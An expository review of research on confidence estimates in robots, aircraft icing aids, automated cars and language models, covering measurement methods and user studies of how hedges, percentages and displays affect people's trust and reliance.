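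Alignment quality is harder to measure. Some methods test whether a system ranks outcomes as its user does, but Israelsen and colleagues know of none that can establish whether the model includes everything the user cares about. If a customer wants the truck to avoid potholes and the model doesn't include potholes, comparing rewards won't reveal the omission. No method fully measures past experience either. A system that reports only outcome assessment and solver quality therefore doesn't indicate whether its model is accurate or its task is the right one.

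### Estimating a language model's confidence

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the simplest estimate of its reliability uses the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is about 0.71. Perplexity, a common summary, is one divided by that mean, here about 1.4, and higher values indicate less confidence. This takes almost no extra computation, but the probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. It also measures confidence in a particular wording. If a model would almost always state the same fact but could express it in five equally natural ways, each wording may have a low probability.

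Another method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to the token "true" as the estimate. A user can also ask any model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, or the model can express doubt through hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". Sampling methods put the same question to the model many times and measure how far the answers agree in meaning, regardless of wording. If eight of ten answers give 1961 and two give 1962, a simple estimate of confidence in 1961 is 80 percent. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed.

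*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on the same questions. It measures calibration with expected calibration error and discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120b, whose token probabilities are available, on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

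| Source of the confidence estimate | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges in ordinary answers | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Hedges, when told to hedge if uncertain | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Stated number | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Agreement across samples did best on both measures, though an average gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still very large. The ranking was different for gpt-5-mini on the same questions. Agreement across samples again had the lowest calibration error, at 0.26, against 0.29 for a stated number and 0.48 for ordinary hedges, but its AUROC was only 0.73, while a stated number and instructed hedging both reached 0.81. A designer who wants to flag the riskiest answers might therefore choose a different method from one who wants to display an accurate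 percentage.

To convert hedges into numbers, Tao and colleagues trained a small model on people's ratings of how confident sentences sounded. Its typical error on test sentences was about 7 points out of 100. That figure probably makes hedges seem clearer than they are, because the researchers had discarded ratings far from the average and kept only sentences with at least three ratings left, which reduced 10,000 sentences to about 1,600. Ordinary readers would disagree more about what a hedge means.

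### Do hedges match internal confidence?

Those results compare confidence with accuracy. Researchers have also tested whether a model's words match its own internal confidence, which they estimate by sampling. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call this faithfulness. For a response containing *N* assertions, *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A<sub>N</sub>*, they define it as

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

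Decisiveness (dec) is how certain the assertion sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Internal confidence (conf) is the share of 20 further answers that are consistent with it. Faithfulness is 1 − |dec − conf|. Suppose a model writes that a bridge "probably" opened in 1932. If this sounds 70 percent certain but only 8 of the 20 agree, faithfulness is 1 − |0.7 − 0.4| = 0.7.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and averaged the faithfulness scores so that every level of internal confidence counted equally. A model that always sounded fully certain would score about 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, so most did no better than a model that never hedged. Many seldom hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. Using the best of four simple instructions for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Longer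 prompts that told models to reflect on their certainty improved faithfulness by up to 61 percent. Another language model judged how decisive each assertion sounded, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.67), so small differences between models mean little.

Methods designed to match a model's confidence to its accuracy can reduce faithfulness. Liu and colleagues tried three, and two of them lowered faithfulness from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. The third, temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities by a single number fitted on separate questions, changed faithfulness by less than 0.1 in either direction. A model can also be perfectly faithful when it is wrong, if it is internally certain of a false answer and states it without hedging. Faithfulness therefore helps a user decide whether to follow an answer only to the extent that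 the model's internal confidence tracks accuracy.

A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way. If "perhaps" always accompanied 90 percent internal confidence, users could learn to read it as 90 percent, or software could convert it to that number. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence across the sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

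The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, on new questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on questions from a different dataset. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A translation from phrases to confidence levels learned on trivia questions could therefore be badly wrong for mathematics. Most phrases had similar average confidences, so the choice between "probably" and "I think" conveyed little about confidence.

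The order of the phrases, from least to most confident, seemed more stable. For most models, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or higher. But much of this came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Newer models may do better, but for most of those tested, the presence of a hedge was more informative than which hedge it was. When Liu and Cohan prompted four of the models to reflect on their certainty, the phrases' average confidences became even more alike.

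### Where these estimates fail

Robots and language models both estimate their reliability largely from their own outputs, so a mistake in what they have learned or assumed can affect the estimate as well as the answer. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush where escape is hardest. If the truck's model assumes the gang always gives chase, none of its simulations will include an ambush, however many it runs. Their framework also assumes that perception is accurate, so a truck that misreads its own position could still report high confidence. Similarly, a language model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all 20 samples, and their agreement would then indicate complete confidence in a false answer, because sampling reveals only errors that vary between answers.

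Comparing a system's estimates with real results shows whether the estimates are accurate. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A robot that predicts a 5 percent chance of success and succeeds 5 percent of the time gets a Brier score of 0.0475, close to the perfect score of zero. The robot usually fails, but its estimate is accurate, so its user would know not to send it.

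A good record under familiar conditions may not carry over to new ones. The surrogate for the trusted solver was trained on 341 road networks, and its predictions could be poor for a network unlike any of them. In the hedging results, the errors grew when the questions came from a different dataset. Israelsen and colleagues describe robots that check for unfamiliar conditions while they work, and recalculate their outcome assessment when the surprise index shows that events no longer fit the model. This only works for changes that the robot's sensors and model can register.

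Even an accurate estimate can hide the case that matters to the user. A robot that gains 10 points in nine runs out of ten and loses 30 in the other gets an outcome score of 0.5. So does a robot that gains 90 points in one run out of ten and loses about 3 in each of the rest. Both would be labeled "good", although the second misses the user's standard nine times in ten. Hedges have the same weakness. If "I think" corresponds to an average confidence of 70 percent, it may appear both on an answer that the model gives every time and on one that it gives only four times in ten, and the user cannot tell which one they are seeing.

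## Do confidence displays help pilots, robot operators and drivers?

An accurate reliability estimate helps only if the person who sees it acts on it in time. Researchers have tested this mainly in simulators, where they can make an automated system fail at planned times and compare people who can see its confidence with people who cannot. In most of these experiments, displaying confidence improved performance. The effect on reported trust was much less consistent, and some displays required a lot of attention.

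### Pilots and in-flight icing

Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. The right response depends on where the ice has formed, and a pilot close to the ground has little time to find out. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect icing and respond to it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw its confidence change during the flight. In *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) describes the display as a line graph of current and past confidence.

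The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls. They also judged the aid's accuracy more precisely, and they were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

An invented example shows how the graph could have led to more reversals. Suppose the right response fails to bring a quick improvement 20 percent of the time, and the wrong response fails 90 percent of the time. A pilot follows the aid's advice and nothing improves. If the pilot knows only that the aid is right 80 percent of the time, the chance that the advice was wrong is now about 53 percent, and it is the same on every approach where this happens. If the pilot can see that the aid's confidence in this case was 50 percent, the chance is about 82 percent, and the pilot should try something else. If its confidence was 95 percent, the chance is only about 19 percent, and the pilot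 should probably persist.

The experiment cannot separate the benefit of the current value from that of the trend, because the graph showed both. The pilots were also instructors, and they would have expected ice because they were flying 28 approaches to test an icing aid. A less experienced pilot, surprised by ice after months without any, might not look at the graph.

An earlier simulator experiment tested two kinds of icing aid with 27 pilots, who flew 20 approaches each. Nine had a status display, which described the icing condition, nine had a command display, which gave instructions, and nine had no aid. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The harm from inaccurate information was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

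The difference between the displays makes sense, because a pilot who reads a wrong diagnosis still has to choose an action, and may notice while choosing that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is handling. A pilot can carry out a wrong instruction without that step. The researchers concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a confidence figure would be most useful next to an instruction, where it gives the pilot a reason to stop and check.

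### Robot operators and truck dispatchers

In the crater-and-debris experiment, Conlon and colleagues found fewer failures and more aborts when a confidence label appeared above the map. They measured the strength of the effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.22 for the label and 0.35 for the difference between a robot that drove well and one that chose many of its moves at random.

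The bonus rules suggest that the rise in aborts was reasonable rather than overcautious. An abort left a participant with two of the five points for the task. Participants lost three points for steering 30 moves by hand, so on a map 31 squares wide, driving the whole way manually could earn about the same as aborting. Leaving everything to the robot was better than aborting only if the robot had more than a 40 percent chance of success. Aborting at once after seeing "very bad" was therefore often a good decision. Because participants lost points for taking over, the rules may also explain why they sometimes left the robot in control even on maps with a bad label, which Conlon and colleagues suggest could be a bias towards automation.

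According to Conlon and colleagues, the software computed each label by simulating the robot's planned policy, but half of the participants had a robot that departed from its policy on many moves. Labels computed this way would have been too optimistic for those robots, even in the group that was supposed to get accurate ones. They could still have helped by distinguishing easy maps from hard ones, which may be why failures fell anyway.

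Israelsen and Ahmed summarise an experiment in which participants could not take over from a simulated delivery truck. The 255 participants, recruited online, each made 40 decisions about whether to dispatch the truck through a road network with a motorcycle gang on it. Some saw the truck's outcome assessment, some its solver quality, and some both. Seeing either or both had a strong positive effect on the total delivery score and a weaker positive effect on reported trust, but hardly changed how long people took to decide.

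Because these participants could only send the truck or hold it back, the higher scores must have come from better choices about when to rely on it. The experiment does not show whether people would choose as well if they had more options, or if a faulty model of the road network made the displayed scores less accurate.

### Drivers who may have to take over

Cars with conditional automation can drive themselves under certain conditions but need a driver who is ready to take over when the system reaches its limits. A driver who has been reading or using a tablet then has a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and steer. A common measure of how well a takeover goes is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car travelling at 30 metres a second towards a stationary lorry 60 metres away has a time to collision of two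 seconds. The lower this figure falls during a takeover, the closer the car comes to a crash.

In two simulator experiments from 2013, displaying the automation's uncertainty led to safer or faster takeovers, but it raised trust in one and lowered it in the other. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a schematic face with an uncertain expression on the instrument panel in unclear situations. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers who saw the face had more time to collision when they took over and trusted the automation more. Helldin and colleagues tested 59 drivers in simulated snow and showed some of them seven bars that indicated how certain the automation was. Those drivers took over faster than drivers without the bars, even though they had spent more time on other tasks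 and less time watching the road, but they trusted the automation less.

These results are compatible because the safety of a takeover depends on what the driver is doing when the automation fails, which average trust predicts poorly. Suppose drivers without a display trust the car at 65 out of 100 in all weather, while drivers with one trust it at 80 in clear conditions and 40 in bad ones. If a quarter of the drive is in bad conditions, the display raises average trust to 70. If three quarters of it is, the display lowers average trust to 50. In both cases, the display makes drivers more wary in bad conditions, when wariness is most needed.

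This may be what happened in 2013. The face appeared only in unclear situations, so its absence could have reassured drivers the rest of the time, while the drivers in the snow probably saw signs of uncertainty for much of the trip. Kunze reviews evidence that human-like features raise trust whatever a system's reliability, so the face itself might instead have made drivers more trusting. Or the two groups may have started with different opinions of automated cars.

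### Trust and behaviour in fog

A later experiment, *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), measured trust at several levels of uncertainty. In it, 34 people sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a British motorway at 70 miles an hour for 20 minutes. Fog reduced visibility in four steps, from about a kilometre to 91 metres. The researchers chose fog because it interferes with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and because people new to automated cars would find it a believable source of trouble.

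One group in the experiment saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, with a number that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The panel also flashed red for half a second at each increase. The other group had no such display. Both groups did a visual search task on a tablet, and at intervals the experimenter asked them how much they trusted the system at that moment to drive safely, as a percentage.

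Drivers with the heartbeat trusted the car less as the fog thickened, and they solved fewer search problems. In the last 40 seconds before the failure, when the fog was thickest, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by about 22 percentage points. Drivers without the heartbeat could see the fog just as well, but their trust did not change with it and their attention did not shift significantly. The display gave trust a higher resolution, in Lee and See's terms.

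The system failed once, near the end, when a stationary vehicle blocked the lane while another car was passing on the right. Seven seconds before the collision, it prompted the driver to take over. At 70 miles an hour, the stationary vehicle was then about 220 metres away, well beyond the 91 metres of visibility.

| Average during the takeover | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
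| Lowest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

Drivers with the display reacted about as quickly as the others, but they kept a larger margin and swerved less sharply. Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The most likely reason for them is that drivers with the display already knew more about the traffic around them. Midway through the drive, the researchers had frozen the simulation, blanked every screen and asked questions about the scene, and the drivers with the display got more of them right.

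Drivers who ignored the fog may not have known that it affects the car's sensors. If so, a sentence in the instructions could have provided some of the display's benefit by making them more careful, though it would not have helped with sources of uncertainty that drivers cannot see through the windscreen. Everyone also experienced the fog levels in the same order, so the changes in trust could partly reflect time spent in the car.

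### The cost in attention

Drivers who had the heartbeat display reported significantly more effort than the others, and in interviews they particularly disliked having to check it constantly. They solved fewer search problems even in clear air, when the display showed the lowest uncertainty. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12 percent of their time looking at the display instead of the road. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep up this effort on long trips in a car that rarely fails.

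The time and attention a confidence display takes depend largely on how often a person has to look at it. The truck dispatchers read a score once, before each decision, and took no longer to decide. But a score given before a trip goes out of date when conditions change. Conlon and colleagues warn that an early self-assessment can quickly become outdated during a long or complex task, and that an operator may then push the robot beyond its abilities. A live display avoids this problem only if people keep checking it.

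Designers can reduce the need to check by using signals that people notice without looking directly at them. In his doctoral research, Kunze compared the heartbeat display with one that used a light strip and a vibrating seat. With the light strip and seat, drivers glanced at the instruments less and reported less effort, while the benefits for trust and driving remained. Kunze also reports that the line graph in the pilots' icing aid improved performance without demanding too much of their attention.

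More detail tends to increase the burden on users again. A driver might want to know whether the steering or the braking is in doubt, which a single confidence figure for the whole car does not show. Separate figures could also prevent trust in one function from affecting trust in another. Kunze describes an experiment by Keller and Rice in which 36 people watched two gauges, each with an automated aid that warned of faults. When one aid was perfect and the other was not, people monitored both gauges about equally well, as if they had merged the aids into one system of middling reliability. This conflicts with the evidence that operators of simulated process plants trusted separate controllers independently of each other. Keller and Rice's two aids looked alike and used the same recorded voice, which may have encouraged people to treat them as one.

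In Rice and Geels's follow-up with four gauges, people who knew each aid's reliability made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often. That supports showing a separate reliability figure for each aid, at least when someone's whole job is to watch gauges. For drivers, Kunze's simulator study of function-specific displays led him to warn about workload.

The choice of visual signal matters too. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, asked 46 people to rank three versions of each of 11 visual cues, including size, brightness, flashing and colour, drawn over a picture of the road. Participants ranked changes of hue most consistently, with average scores of 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed control, where 1 is perfect. People in preliminary tests had struggled with the ideas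 of system uncertainty and reliability, so the researchers asked participants to rank the pictures by urgency instead. The experiment therefore shows that people agree on which colours look urgent, but not that a driver would read red as "the car is unsure of its steering" and act accordingly.

### Passengers and pedestrians

Passengers who cannot take over driving may still want to know how certain a car is. Colley and colleagues studied this using online videos in which lines on the road showed where vehicles were likely to go, coloured from blue for high certainty to red for low certainty. In the first study, 280 people watched a two-minute simulated ride with one of 12 designs or with no lines. None of the designs produced a significant difference in trust.

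In the second study, 238 people watched nearly seven minutes of real footage. Each person saw the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. The planned path raised average trust from 3.41 to 3.71 out of 5. The predicted paths of other vehicles raised ratings of how well the car steered from 5.14 out of 7, with no paths shown, to 6.03. But a human had driven the car for the recording, and the driving was identical in every version, so the display raised the steering ratings without any change in the steering.

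Colley and colleagues argue that such lines can help calibrate passengers' expectations, but acknowledge that testing this would require cars of different ability. Their results show only that the lines raised trust and some ratings of the car's ability, which is an improvement only if passengers had underrated the car. One participant, however, wrote that the colours raised doubts about whether the car could drive at all.

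*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence percentages for pedestrians in virtual reality. Twenty-six people stood beside a two-lane street at night as a driverless car approached. In some trials, a screen on the car's front read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90 or 20 percent, and the car braked steadily. In others, the car showed no number and signalled uncertainty by slowing, speeding up and slowing again, more abruptly when confidence was low. In every trial, it stopped and projected a green crossing onto the road.

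Participants trusted the car more and felt safer when its confidence was high. They also preferred a displayed confidence percentage to hesitant braking, but the cars with a percentage also drove more smoothly, which could explain the preference. No trial had steady braking without a percentage, so the experiment did not test whether displaying one was better than displaying nothing.

The drop in trust at 20 percent is hard to judge. The car stopped every time, so the low figure did not correspond to worse performance in the experiment, but a pedestrian who sees 20 percent and waits is acting sensibly on the information available. The percentage showed the car's confidence about the pedestrian's intention, while the pedestrian needed to know whether the car would stop. A cautious car stops when it is unsure, so it can show a low percentage and still be very likely to stop. One participant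 said, "All I need to know is whether I can cross," and four others thought the number was the battery level.

In the interviews, twelve participants said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. Luo and colleagues suggest that people care more about confidence when a mistake could hurt them. They contrast their results with a 2025 study of delivery robots by Cumbal and colleagues, in which displaying confidence made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures.

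### What simulators and short sessions cannot show

In the fog experiment, the only failure happened when the heartbeat was fastest. Real systems also fail when their confidence is high, and a display could make those failures more dangerous by encouraging drivers to relax. Drivers in the snow experiment did look away from the road more when they had the bars.

Suppose drivers handle 90 percent of failures safely when a display has alerted them, 50 percent when a calm display has let them relax, and 65 percent with no display. If the display signals uncertainty before eight failures out of ten, drivers handle an average of 8.2 of the ten safely, compared with 6.5 without it. If it signals uncertainty before only three, they handle 6.2 and would be safer with no display. The benefit therefore depends on how well the display distinguishes impending failures from normal operation. The fog experiment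 fixed this in advance by tying the heartbeat to the visibility. The robot experiment included random labels, and people tended to follow those too.

Failures are also much more common in simulators than on the road. Kunze and colleagues let the automation fail only once because repeated takeovers would be unrealistic, but even one failure in 20 minutes is far more than a driver should expect. Their drivers had practised emergency manoeuvres for at least half an hour beforehand. In ordinary use, nearly every period of high uncertainty would end without incident, so drivers might learn to ignore the display, as operators do with alarms that are usually false.

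There is a little evidence from longer use. Kunze describes a study by Large and colleagues in which drivers made a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days and could do whatever they liked while the car drove itself. Some had a display that showed the condition of each sensor in green, amber or red. When an emergency came on the fourth day, these drivers had their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel sooner than those without the display, so the benefit can last at least a few days. But Kunze and colleagues also cite earlier work by Large and others in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. A driver who has owned such a car for a year and never needed the display may be more like those people than like the drivers in the five-day study.

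## What do people do when a language model says how sure it is?

A driver can compare a confidence display with the road, but someone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question often has only the answer to go on. The answer's wording therefore acts as an assurance, even if no one designed it as one. Researchers have studied how confident people become after reading ordinary answers, and how they respond when designers add hedges, percentages, highlighting or sources.

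### Do readers' beliefs match the model's confidence?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people recruited online to judge answers from three language models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. The researchers measured the models' internal confidence from their token probabilities, which participants never saw.

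In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. They overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the exam questions, and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

Some of the overestimation probably arose because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 63 percent of the trivia questions in the experiment, but on 85 percent of the larger sample from which they were drawn. People who based their expectations on everyday use would have expected too much. But the choice of questions would not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

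In the second experiment, each explanation began with a version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and the researchers varied its length. Participants' confidence fell with each step down in stated certainty and rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words. Length was a misleading implicit assurance, in Israelsen and Ahmed's sense, because across the three models participants were most confident after long explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54, against 0.57 for the briefest version).

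Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the responses where the two agreed, such as low-confidence answers worded with "I am not sure."

| Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
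| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUROC. This was a simulation, since nobody used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give the best results on the same data, but that choice doesn't explain the whole improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, people reading GPT-3.5's explanations had a calibration error of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, still better than with default explanations.

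Participants' own answers did not improve. On the exam questions, they answered after reading the model's answer and chose the same one 82 percent of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but they did not have better answers of their own.

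A warning about a doubtful answer helps most when the user has a good way to check it. In the earlier example, the warning on 30 tasks raised the total correct from 80 to 86 only because the user could do 70 percent of those tasks correctly herself. If she could do only a third of them, she would get 10 right, compared with the system's 15, and the total would fall to 75. If she could look the answers up and get 90 percent right, the total would rise to 92.

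Asking a model to express doubt can also introduce errors into its explanation. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When prompted to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### How much does a phrase change reliance?

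An earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) suggests that the grammar of a hedge affects how well it works. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), hedges that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while impersonal ones such as "there is an uncertainty, but..." were less effective.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured reliance separately for each phrase an AI agent might use. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I think it's...". The answer itself was hidden, so participants had little but the wording to help them choose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up later.

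| Opening words | Share who relied on the agent |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

With 25 people, one person's choice moves a figure by four percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little. Phrases in the middle divided people roughly in half, which makes them poor signals. If a designer uses "I think" to tell users to check an answer, many of them won't.

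People relied on plain statements that expressed neither certainty nor doubt, such as "The answer is...", 86 percent of the time, nearly as often as they relied on confident ones. This makes it a bigger problem that models rarely hedge in ordinary answers, because omitting a hedge when the model's internal confidence is low gives users roughly the same impression as expressing certainty.

The percentages are probably a poor guide to everyday reliance. Participants faced no penalty for looking something up, whereas real users are often in a hurry. Real users also see a complete answer, which may look plausible enough to outweigh a hedge at the start.

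Zhou and colleagues attributed the scarcity of hedges partly to training. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new answers accordingly. One publicly available reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices behind it showed a much smaller bias, with hedges in 5.02 percent of rejected answers and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. So people use hedges sensibly when deciding what to rely on, but slightly prefer answers without them, and training can amplify that preference. The study's models and data date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the bias may differ in current systems.

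### Shaded words and scored steps

A hedge at the start of a long answer does not show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. Their 192 participants, most with a university degree, each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, whose answers were wrong half the time. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

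One group saw no confidence information, and another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer's main claim, with a score for each. A fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model's token probability was lower.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
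|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Scored steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent, but agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so accuracy did not improve. In signal detection terms, people accepted answers more readily (the criterion moved from about −0.49 to −0.70) but became only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (*d′* rose only from 0.90 to 1.02).

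Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking doubtful words could make people more accepting because the shading provides local reassurance. That is plausible, since most of the text stays unmarked and readers may assume it is safe. The shading was also based on token probabilities, so a false claim in predictable wording may get no shading at all. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

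The scored steps left agreement almost unchanged, but people checked outside sources less. Link clicks fell from about 0.56 per question to 0.32, and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. People may have used the diagram instead of checking, especially since it already set out arguments on both sides.

People can check less without doing worse if they check the right things. In the group with scored steps, people searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right (0.34 against 0.16 searches per question). The groups with no display and with shaded words showed no significant difference of this kind. The diagram may have directed people's effort towards the doubtful answers, but they got no more questions right. The questions were hard for people without medical training, and one participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got only half of them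 right.

This experiment can't show which level of detail is best, because the displays also differed in where their scores came from. The word shading used token probabilities, while the other two displays used scores that the model stated when prompted. The researchers also chose answers without regard to the quality of their scores, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of current systems. Scores that separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably might have produced better results in every format.

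Advice on what to check may be more useful than finer markings. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI-written texts and mark what they doubted. The readers doubted single words, whole passages, and sometimes the relation between two sentences. One noticed that, according to the text, people observed an astronomical object in 1054 but first detected it in 1968. Neither date looks wrong alone, so shading individual words could easily fail to reveal the contradiction.

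The researchers then built a system that groups doubtful content into items to check, ranks them, and gives a reason and a possible response for each. In a test with 18 people who had a limited budget for checking, participants checked more efficiently and reported a lower workload with the system than with confidence cues alone. The sample was small, and the comparison does not show whether either display was better than none.

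### What do users think "confidence" means?

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use AI tools at least weekly. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

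These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes "85 percent" as the chance of being right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong. One participant instead took high confidence as a sign that the system had already checked, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". On her reading, even a well-calibrated score would be dangerous, because she would not check answers with a known rate of error.

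Confidence scores are also hard to compare across systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams drawn from 23 experienced players worked with AI agents built by different people. Each team answered on its own, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. In one case, one agent gave the wrong chemical element with 93 percent confidence, while the other gave the right one with 87 percent.

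When people and agents disagreed, picking an answer by the agents' confidence did little better than chance. Players missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities to gain from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7 percent of cases, so excess trust was not their only problem. They also gave agreement too much weight. If one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct one 64.5 percent of the time. A second opinion can therefore reassure people even when it is wrong, and it may outweigh the confidence displayed beside it.

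Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who use generative AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a larger confidence bubble, a percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing. The researchers varied whether the confidence shown was high or low independently of whether the answer was right.

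On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked with low confidence at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost the same small amount (3.77 against 3.62), so an arbitrary confidence marking affected these ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

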